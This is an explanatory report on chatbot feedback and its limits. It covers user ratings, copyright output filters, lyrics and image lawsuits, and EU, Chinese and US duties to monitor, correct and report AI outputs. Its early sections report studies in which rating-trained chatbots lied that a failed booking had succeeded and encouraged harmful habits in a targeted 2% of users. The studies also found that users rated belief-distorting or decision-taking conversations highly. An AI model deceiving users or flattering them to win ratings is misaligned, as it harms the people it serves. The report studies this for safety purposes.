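The team also decided against using predicted thumbs up as a direct reward. Users tend to rate a chatbot's final answer but not its clarifying questions, which favours long answers over useful questions. They also give many thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The team uses these predictions only to help choose which answers become training examples. Even a perfect prediction would serve the team's goal of engagement, and people may keep talking to a character for reasons that don't benefit them.

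### How much users' comments are worth

Developers can also train on what users write in reply to an answer, such as "You forgot to label the axis". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found that in longer ones, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and training on some of the praise could do harm. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked the chatbot for doing things it should have refused. Training on answers rewritten in response to criticism improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

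Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by deleting a condition from a database command so that it erased every user. A model then revised each answer twice, once with a comment on the error and once without. They repeated this on 1,000 real conversations, using the users' own comments. A model judge also compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision with the comment fixed the error and the one without it did not.

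| Answers and revising model | Repaired without the comment | Repaired with the comment | Judge preferred the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Comments helped in every case, but the judge often failed to prefer the repaired answer. Models acting as judges also have more trouble recognising the errors that a model can't find without help. A developer that used a judge to decide which feedback to keep might therefore discard the most informative comments.

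The results for real conversations are less certain. A repair counted as successful if it did what the user had asked, and the software's judgments agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). If a user insisted on a wrong dose, an answer that adopted that dose could count as repaired. The researchers also had to remove comments that applied to only one person, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the comments applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

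### Pleasing the people most at risk

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown that training on user ratings could teach a chatbot to deceive users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

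In another scenario, users discussed problems such as drug use with the chatbot as if it were a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

An A/B test would probably miss this change or show it as an improvement. If the share of thumbs up among the 2% rose from 40% to 90% and nobody else's ratings changed, the overall share would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the data. When the researchers used a model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but began talking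 people out of travelling.

The researchers had designed the users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*, using software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions, such as by scripting every message to a partner. Users gave each of the three kinds a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

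Ratings were lower when users noticed the harm. Conversations in which users sent a message Claude had written for them, then said in the same conversation that they regretted it, were rated well below average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were still rated above average, presumably because those users didn't know the belief was false.

The comparison has limits because people chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced this behaviour much. Combining ratings with other standards may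 therefore remove the incentive to mislead people without creating an incentive to avoid misleading them.

### Reporting a fault or defining a good answer

Suppose users give a thumbs down to 100 of a chatbot's answers about medicine. Sixty of the answers are wrong, and the other 40 are correct but unwelcome. If pharmacists review all 100 at a minute each, they find the 60 wrong answers and spend 40 minutes on false alarms. If the developer instead turns the ratings into a reward, 40% of them train the model away from correct answers, and nobody has to check those answers first. The reward also favours any wrong answer that users gave a thumbs up.

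User ratings can help reviewers find faulty outputs as long as badly rated outputs are wrong more often than others, because reviewers can discard the mistaken ratings. Ratings used as a training reward have to be much more accurate, since training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including wrong answers that users tend to rate highly. Ratings of code come closest to meeting that standard because programmers can run the code, and a company can see whether they kept it. A parent who asks what dose of medicine to give a sick child usually has no such test, and may rate the answer before giving the medicine.

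The two uses can happen in sequence. Users and testers notice a fault, people define it and check examples, and training then uses that definition instead of the original ratings. OpenAI used a sycophancy score of this kind as a reward in training GPT-5. A model can learn to raise such a score without fixing the fault, so reviewers still have to read some of the answers it rates highly.

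## Finding and blocking outputs that copy protected works

A chatbot that recites a pop song's lyrics word for word will probably please the person who asked for them, so user ratings won't expose the copying. A reviewer who checks the answer for accuracy won't object either, because the words are right. Developers have to compare outputs with the originals to find copying, and they need a rule for how much similarity is too much before they can block it.

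### How a model comes to repeat its training data

Training on a text makes each of its tokens more probable after the tokens before it. A text that appears once among billions usually has only a slight effect. A famous lyric that hundreds of websites have copied has that effect hundreds of times, until the model memorises the lyric, which means it gives almost all the probability to the exact next word.

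The chance that a model recites a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a 100-token lyric has a probability of 50%, the chance of reciting the whole lyric is 0.5^100, less than one in a million trillion trillion. At 99% per token it is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A model can recite the lyric this way without storing it as a file.

Near copies are more common than perfect ones. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it has only a 2% chance of reproducing a 400-token lyric perfectly, but on average it would get just four tokens wrong. Models memorise only part of their training data, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes recovering long passages of books from commercial models despite their safeguards.

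Copied text can also come from a document the chatbot retrieved while answering or one the user pasted in. The text may be identical whatever its source, but engineers can correct a retrieved document far more easily than they can remove memorised text from the model's weights.

### Matching text against an index

Software can check text by splitting an output into overlapping runs of words and looking up each run in an index of protected works. It usually ignores capitals and punctuation, and converts each run into a number so it can search a very large index quickly.

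Suppose the index contains this invented 18-word sentence: "The lamplighter counted seven herons on the frozen canal, and none of them would tell him the time." The table compares it with three possible outputs, using runs of five words.

| Output | Five-word runs that match | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| The lamplighter counted seven herons on the icy canal, and none of them would tell him the time. | 9 of 14 | 10 words |
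| He asked three strangers, and none of them would tell him the time. | 5 of 9 | 9 words |
| Seven herons stood on the frozen canal. The lamplighter counted them, but not one would say what time it was. | 0 of 16 | 4 words |

The first output copies the original with one word changed. The second shares only an ordinary phrase with the original, yet more than half of its runs match. The third retells the original and has no matching runs. A rule that flagged any shared run of ten words would catch only the first output, and one that required twelve would catch none of them.

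Near-exact matching allows for small changes by lining up the two texts and counting the words they share in the same order. The copy shares 17 of the original's 18 words. The retelling and the innocent sentence share nine each, so any threshold low enough to catch the retelling will also catch the innocent sentence.

Renaming every variable in copied code breaks up the matching text without changing what the program does. Software can compare the structure of programs instead, but programmers often solve routine problems in the same way without copying one another, so similar structure may not indicate copying.

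### Images, music and names

Two images can look alike even if none of their pixels match, so software compares simplified versions. One method shrinks each picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. If two pictures differ in only a few squares, one may be a copy of the other. The method still works after resizing, but cropping or mirroring a picture can change many squares.

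Another method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that also let Clio group similar conversations. Software often measures the similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*).

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Embeddings can find a picture that someone has cropped or recoloured. They can also give a high score to two photographs of the same tower taken by different tourists, even though neither tourist copied the other.

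An audio fingerprint of a song records which frequencies are loudest at each moment. It can identify a particular recording, even with some background noise, but if a model produces a famous melody with a new voice and instruments, the output may not match any recording. To find the melody, software can compare the steps in pitch between notes, which stay the same if the tune moves to another key. Short sequences of steps occur in many unrelated songs, so a short match alone does not show copying.

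Developers can also block the names of characters and artists, either in prompts or in outputs. This takes little computation and needs no index of works. But if someone describes a cartoon character without naming it, the model may still draw it. Blocking the name can also stop a student from getting help with an essay about the cartoon. Blocking an artist's name may prevent pictures that only imitate the artist's style, which copyright generally doesn't protect.

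### The checks in Copilot and Gemini

The coding assistant Copilot compares its suggestions with an index of all public code on GitHub.com. According to GitHub, the comparison covers the suggestion and surrounding code of about 150 characters. A copied line as long as the lamplighter sentence (99 characters) would therefore be too short to match by itself. Customers can have Copilot discard matching suggestions or show them with links to the original files and the name of any licence it finds. GitHub's *Find matching code* explains that some versions of Copilot can't block matches and only show the references.

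GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. A programmer who received 200 suggestions a day could get one match a day. The figure counts every match, including code that anyone may reuse, so it isn't a rate of infringement. It also excludes any copying that the check misses. The index used for the check leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. For suggestions that appear as a programmer types, Copilot gives references only for those she accepts, and it doesn't check any that she has altered.

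Google's check can stop an answer partway through. When software requests text from Gemini through Google's programming interface, the response includes a reason for stopping. Google Cloud defines one reason, RECITATION, to mean that the content "may be a recitation from a source". The definition doesn't give the length of text that triggers it.

This check can block people who have permission to use a text. *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on a Google forum, describes frequent recitation stops while a team was extracting text from documents it had the rights to. The team stated its rights in the prompt and described the task as reading scanned pages, but the stops continued. Some responses included a link to the same text on the open web. Google has good reason not to rely on such statements, since anyone could make them falsely. It could instead check a customer's rights once and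 exempt that customer's documents, but that would take staff time for every applicant.

### Why a match doesn't settle the matter

An output that matches an existing work may still be lawful. Much public code has an open-source licence that lets anyone reuse it on certain conditions, which often include keeping the author's name and the licence text. Copying the same 20 lines can therefore be lawful in a program that keeps these details but breach the licence in one that doesn't. The matching text may also be too old for copyright, too ordinary for anyone to own, or the user's own work.

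Copyright law also allows some uses without permission. In the United States, the main exception is fair use, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. European law has narrower exceptions, including quotation, parody and pastiche. IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026) reports on a ruling about pastiche by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Musicians whose sampling falls outside the exception need the rightsholder's permission. Matching software can find the sampled notes, but whether the exception applies depends on how they are used in the new work.

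Other outputs can infringe without matching any text. A new drawing of a protected cartoon character can infringe even if it contains no part of an existing picture. An image with a company's logo can infringe its trade mark even if the rest of the image is original. A close paraphrase of an article can also be a problem, as a case before the Court of Justice shows.

The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google because Gemini allegedly reused its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar would ask whether an article's form of expression is still recognisable in the answer, to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original. Rewording alone would not make such an answer lawful. But the publisher's right covers only the expression, not the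 facts, so a chatbot may report the same news in a different way.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective preventive measures, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. Occasional accidents would not decide the question. On the facts of this case, he thought Google had probably not infringed. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule in the coming months.

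### What a user can check

A user can't search the training data, but she can put a distinctive phrase from the output into a search engine in quotation marks. In the lamplighter example, "seven herons on the frozen canal" is a better choice than "would tell him the time". For pictures, she can use reverse image search and look for logos, signatures and remnants of watermarks. For code, she can read the licence that Copilot links to, though it may be wrong if the person who published the code copied it from someone else.

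The prompt is another clue to copying, because a user who asks for a particular song or character should expect the output to resemble it. Asking the chatbot whether it copied anything is much less useful, because the model has no reliable record of where its words came from.

A search that finds no match is weak evidence that an output wasn't copied, because the source may be behind a paywall, in a printed book or missing from the search engine's index, and a paraphrase may share no phrase with it. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* warns that people who publish copied output without checking it may themselves face legal claims in Germany. The law firm recommends careful checking and, if possible, extensive revision. This is realistic for a song on an album or code in a commercial product, but few people would do it for a birthday card. Changing only some of the words is not enough, since a recognisable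 lyric can still infringe.

### Song lyrics in California and Munich

Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in October 2023 over Claude's use of song lyrics. Anthropic already had filters meant to prevent infringing outputs, which both sides call guardrails. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement about them, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). While the case continues, Anthropic has three main duties:

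- It must keep the guardrails on its current models and products.
- It must apply guardrails to new models and products in a consistent way. It may change them only if they don't become materially less effective.
- If the publishers give written notice that the guardrails are failing, it must investigate. It must then explain in writing when and how it will address the problem, or state clearly that it won't.

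The publishers can then ask the court to intervene. Anthropic did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement left open whether it could train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to stop that training during the case because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*.

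The order doesn't specify how to measure whether a guardrail has become less effective. Suppose the publishers tried 1,000 prompts on the old model and got lyrics from 20 of them, then tried 1,000 on the new model and got lyrics from 30. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though it is a 50% increase. The two sides would need a larger test, and they would have to agree on which prompts were fair.

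Running guardrails can also create evidence against a developer. In October 2025 Judge Lee allowed the publishers to pursue a claim that Anthropic had contributed to its users' infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the guardrails analysed prompts and outputs, which allegedly alerted Anthropic when Claude produced protected lyrics. The judge found it plausible that the company therefore knew of specific cases. She had to assume at that stage that the publishers' allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Anthropic actually knew. The ruling gives developers a reason to act on what their filters find. It could also lead them to monitor outputs less closely, although the January order prevents Anthropic from weakening its guardrails.

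The two sides later argued over who had been requesting the lyrics. Anthropic analysed a sample of five million conversations from a six-month period. Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports that the company found more than 83% of the requests that produced the disputed lyrics came from the publishers or their representatives, who often tried to get around the filters. This suggests that ordinary users rarely obtained the lyrics, although up to 17% of those requests came from other people. Both percentages are shares of the successful requests, so they can't be used to work out how many there were or how many attempts the filters stopped.

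The publishers also object to outputs that no lyrics filter could match. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports their claim that Claude received nearly 120,000 requests for new, "synthetic" lyrics in six months. They say such lyrics compete with human songwriters. Anthropic replies that the publishers could not identify any specific harm to their market. Judge Lee did not rule at a hearing on 21 October 2026. Nine days later, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

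GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine songs after testing ChatGPT and obtaining lyrics by its members, some exact and some slightly altered. The prompts were simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German pop hit. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025).

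OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because ChatGPT generates them in response to prompts (CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* summarises both sides). The court held OpenAI responsible because it controlled the process. A user who "provoked" an output might take over that control, but someone who simply asked for a lyric did not. Under this reasoning, how someone obtained a copy matters as much as the copy itself, so a developer that wants to rely on the exception has to log the prompt. Anthropic's figures are similarly divided between ordinary requests and attempts to get around filters, though under American law.

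The altered lyrics infringed too, because listeners would still recognise them. The court also held that the memorised lyrics were themselves copies, even though the model holds them only as probabilities spread across its weights. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages. An output filter could satisfy only part of this order, since the lyrics would still be in the weights.

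OpenAI has appealed the judgment, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), OpenAI says the ruling misunderstands how models work, because models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that someone could simply retrieve.

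The Munich court has since applied the same reasoning to music. On 31 July 2026 it ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the decision concerns models that, given fairly simple prompts, reproduce the works they were trained on.

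### Watermarks and missing licence notices

The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about what a model contains. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Justice Joanna Smith ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Munich court considered a different model and different evidence, so both courts could be right about the facts. Getty has permission to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

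Getty had also complained about copied pictures in the outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), Stability had blocked the examples in evidence, which gave Getty most of what it wanted from the claim. The block therefore ended this part of the dispute, and the court did not rule on whether those outputs were unlawful.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some older versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with watermarks from Getty or its subsidiary iStock (Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025)). A watermark is easy for a model to learn because it appears on so many training pictures. A search for copied photographs would miss a watermark on a newly generated image, but software that looks for logos could find it.

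The judge had no evidence that any user in Britain had generated such a watermark. She considered it "impossible" to know how many had appeared in real use, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case*. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so Stability had no complete log to search. A developer that kept its users' pictures could have estimated the number by searching a random sample for the logo.

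In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, an American appeal court, ruled on missing licence notices. Programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code almost word for word without their names or licence terms. They sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act rather than for copyright infringement. That section prohibits removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence. It allows damages of up to $25,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, and this is probably one reason the programmers chose it.

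The court dismissed this claim on 16 September 2026. It held that someone can remove information only from an existing copy that contains it, as when a publisher reprints a photograph and crops out the photographer's name. The programmers themselves said that Copilot predicts code from statistical patterns. The judges concluded that Copilot had not removed the notices, because it creates new works that never contained them.

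The appeal judges rejected the lower court's requirement that the output be identical to the original, so imperfect copying was not the reason the programmers lost. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* explains that small cosmetic changes won't necessarily protect someone who copies a work and strips out its notice. The judges compared Copilot with a search engine, which retrieves and displays stored copies. Mondaq concludes that a system that retrieved an existing file and left out its notice might be treated differently. A developer whose coding agent looks up files while it works therefore can't assume that the ruling covers the agent.

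The judges also expressly left open whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, and the programmers' claims for breach of contract are still before the lower court. The judges refused to consider the programmers' argument that the companies removed the notices from the training data, because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier (A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Finds LLM Coding Agent Outputs Did Not Violate Digital Millenium* (2026)). The links to original files are as useful to Copilot users as before, because open-source licences still have conditions.

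### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Two measures in the code's copyright chapter deal with outputs and complaints.

Measure 1.4 commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether a developer puts the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

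Under Measure 1.5, signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints electronically. Complaints must be precise, supported by evidence and about a breach of the chapter's commitments. Signatories must handle them diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one from the same rightsholder that they have already answered.

Neither measure sets a match length, an acceptable error rate or a fixed deadline. This lets a developer use text matching for lyrics and another method for music, and lets smaller companies do less than large ones. But a rightsholder who complains that a model recited a poem has no specific limit or deadline to hold the developer to. The Concord order is firmer on this point, since Anthropic must either say when and how it will deal with a reported problem or openly decline to. Following the code also doesn't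 guarantee compliance with copyright law, so a signatory with a reasonable filter could still lose a case like GEMA's.

### The dispute over filtering

The main objection to output filters is that they block lawful quotation and parody along with infringement. A teacher may want four lines of a song to discuss in class, and a critic may need to quote the paragraph she is criticizing. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's outputs contain long matches to protected works, and 50 of these outputs infringe while 150 are lawful. A filter that stops 90% of each kind blocks 45 infringing outputs and 135 lawful ones, so three quarters of the blocks are mistakes even though every text match was correct.

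Raising the minimum match length would not solve this. Thirty words may be a complete short poem, but they are only 0.03% of a 100,000-word novel, so a filter that allows a thirty-word quotation from the novel will also allow the whole poem. Developers could also consider how much of the work the output contains, but they would need complete copies of the works for comparison.

Parody is less vulnerable to text matching, because a parodist usually changes most of the words. Blocking names is a greater threat, because a parody usually has to mention its target or make it recognisable, and blocking a character's name stops jokes that use it as well as unauthorised comic books.

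Rightsholders reply that filters that look only for identical wording protect too little. In *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomes Szpunar's view that rewording an article doesn't necessarily remove the need for permission. Publishers lose readers when a chatbot's answer replaces the article, even if it uses different sentences. Google says that Gemini creates original outputs and that publishers can opt out, but the council objects that publishers shouldn't have to choose between protecting their work and appearing in search results.

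The council also argues that publishers often can't prove that a chatbot used their work, because the developer has the evidence. It wants developers to make that use traceable. GEMA had to run its own tests of ChatGPT to find the lyrics, and most of the cases that Anthropic counted came from the music publishers' tests of Claude. A publisher with no budget for testing may never learn that a chatbot reproduces its articles.

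The quotation problem is easier to reduce than the dispute suggests, because a filter doesn't have to block every match. Copilot can show the source and licence and let the programmer decide. A chatbot could allow a short quotation with a link and block a complete lyric. It could also record each match, which would help publishers trace how it uses their work. But links don't help a musician whose whole song the chatbot has already reproduced. Paraphrases would also still get through, because a filter loose enough to catch them would also catch sentences like the one about the three strangers.

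## Legal duties to monitor, correct and report

Copyright law pressures companies to check what their AI systems produce. Other laws require some companies to monitor their systems, correct or remove harmful outputs, or report serious failures. Each of these duties covers only certain uses, kinds of content or sizes of model, so a wrong answer from an ordinary chatbot often falls under none of them.

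### Monitoring high-risk systems in the EU

The strictest monitoring rules in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about medicines, but a dosing assistant that a company sells to hospitals could be.

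The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that builds a dosing assistant on someone else's model is the provider of that assistant.

- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
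- **Article 26** requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it.
- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan.

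In a hospital, a pharmacist would need the skill to recognise a wrong dose and the authority to reject it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors she must catch, and trained doctors missed many of the errors planted in the experiments.

None of these duties binds hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter but has little practical effect before those dates, because that chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Once the duties apply, breaches of Articles 14 and 26 can cost a large company up to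 €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, but can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a notice would have the provider's duties without a right to this help.

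The regulation also now lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This rule doesn't require them to look for bias.

### Monitoring the models behind chatbots

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. The duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties.

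Signatories commit to monitoring whether their models' risks remain acceptable after release. They can use user feedback, incident reports and studies of how people use the models, and they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the models. The chapter concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could monitor for all of these without measuring how often its chatbot gets a dose wrong.

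The signatories discussed this monitoring with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office explained how records of real use can complement tests before release. It also said that companies should use clauses that let a developer go further with its own models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one, but only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

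The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover from developers of general-purpose models. Since the same day, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That duty covers ordinary chatbots but doesn't require anyone to check whether the answers are right.

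### Correcting illegal outputs

China has had a general duty of correction since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including ordinary chatbots. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers people using its service for illegal activities must warn them, restrict their access or end it. It must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities.

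The article therefore requires companies to correct the system as well as the output. A draft published in April 2023 gave them three months to prevent a repeat through retraining and similar measures. The final version replaces that deadline with a requirement to act promptly. Regulators apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

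The measures prohibit obscenity and "false and harmful information", which might include an answer recommending a dangerous drug dose. They also prohibit content that incites people to undermine state power or national unity. The process for correcting harmful answers can therefore also make a chatbot suppress political criticism.

The EU's new correction duty is much narrower. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as a general-purpose chatbot if such outputs are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to "correct observed or reported misuse". Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises companies that generate images, video or audio to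 prioritize filtering their training data and classifying prompts and outputs.

The legal test is whether the safeguards were reasonable and worked reliably, so a single bad picture doesn't prove a breach. According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, a provider that runs its system through a website might be expected to follow up cases of misuse. What is expected for an open-source model depends partly on how the developer released it. A company that never looks for misuse would have trouble showing that its safeguards work.

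For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A picture that puts a real woman in a bikini can fall outside it, although the Grok episode included such pictures. The maximum fine, the highest in the Act, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Except for some specialised uses, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform. It can inspect premises, order companies to keep documents and give it access to their systems, and impose daily penalties until they comply.

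### Removing pictures from websites

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

Since 19 May 2026, the law has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule and can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

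The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, such as X. A chatbot that makes a picture in a private conversation generally isn't covered, but the duty applies once someone posts the picture on a covered site or app. The law doesn't require anyone to correct the model, so if a user generates a slightly different picture the next day, the victim may have to find it and send another request.

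### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says providers must report within at most 15 days of becoming aware of an incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

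The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the duty is likely to be broad, with exceptions where another law already requires an equivalent report. Such an exception may cover a hospital's dosing assistant, since makers of medical devices already report injuries under device law. Like Article 72, Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

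Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Act requires them to do this "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If a developer learned that its chatbot's dosing advice had probably led to serious injury, it would have 15 days to report the incident under the Code.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

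The law's narrow definition of critical incidents includes injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through certain dangers such as help with biological weapons. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

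These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to find faults can report later without breaking the rule. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip injured nobody and would not have met California's definition of a reportable incident. But if a reportable incident went unnoticed for that long, a company with 15 days to report it could wait until day 87.

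The table applies the rules to two outputs from a powerful general-purpose chatbot.

| Rule | A wrong dose that seriously harms a child | A realistic sexual image of a woman who did not consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Report within 15 days if the developer learns of the harm and a link is likely | Possibly, if the image causes serious harm |
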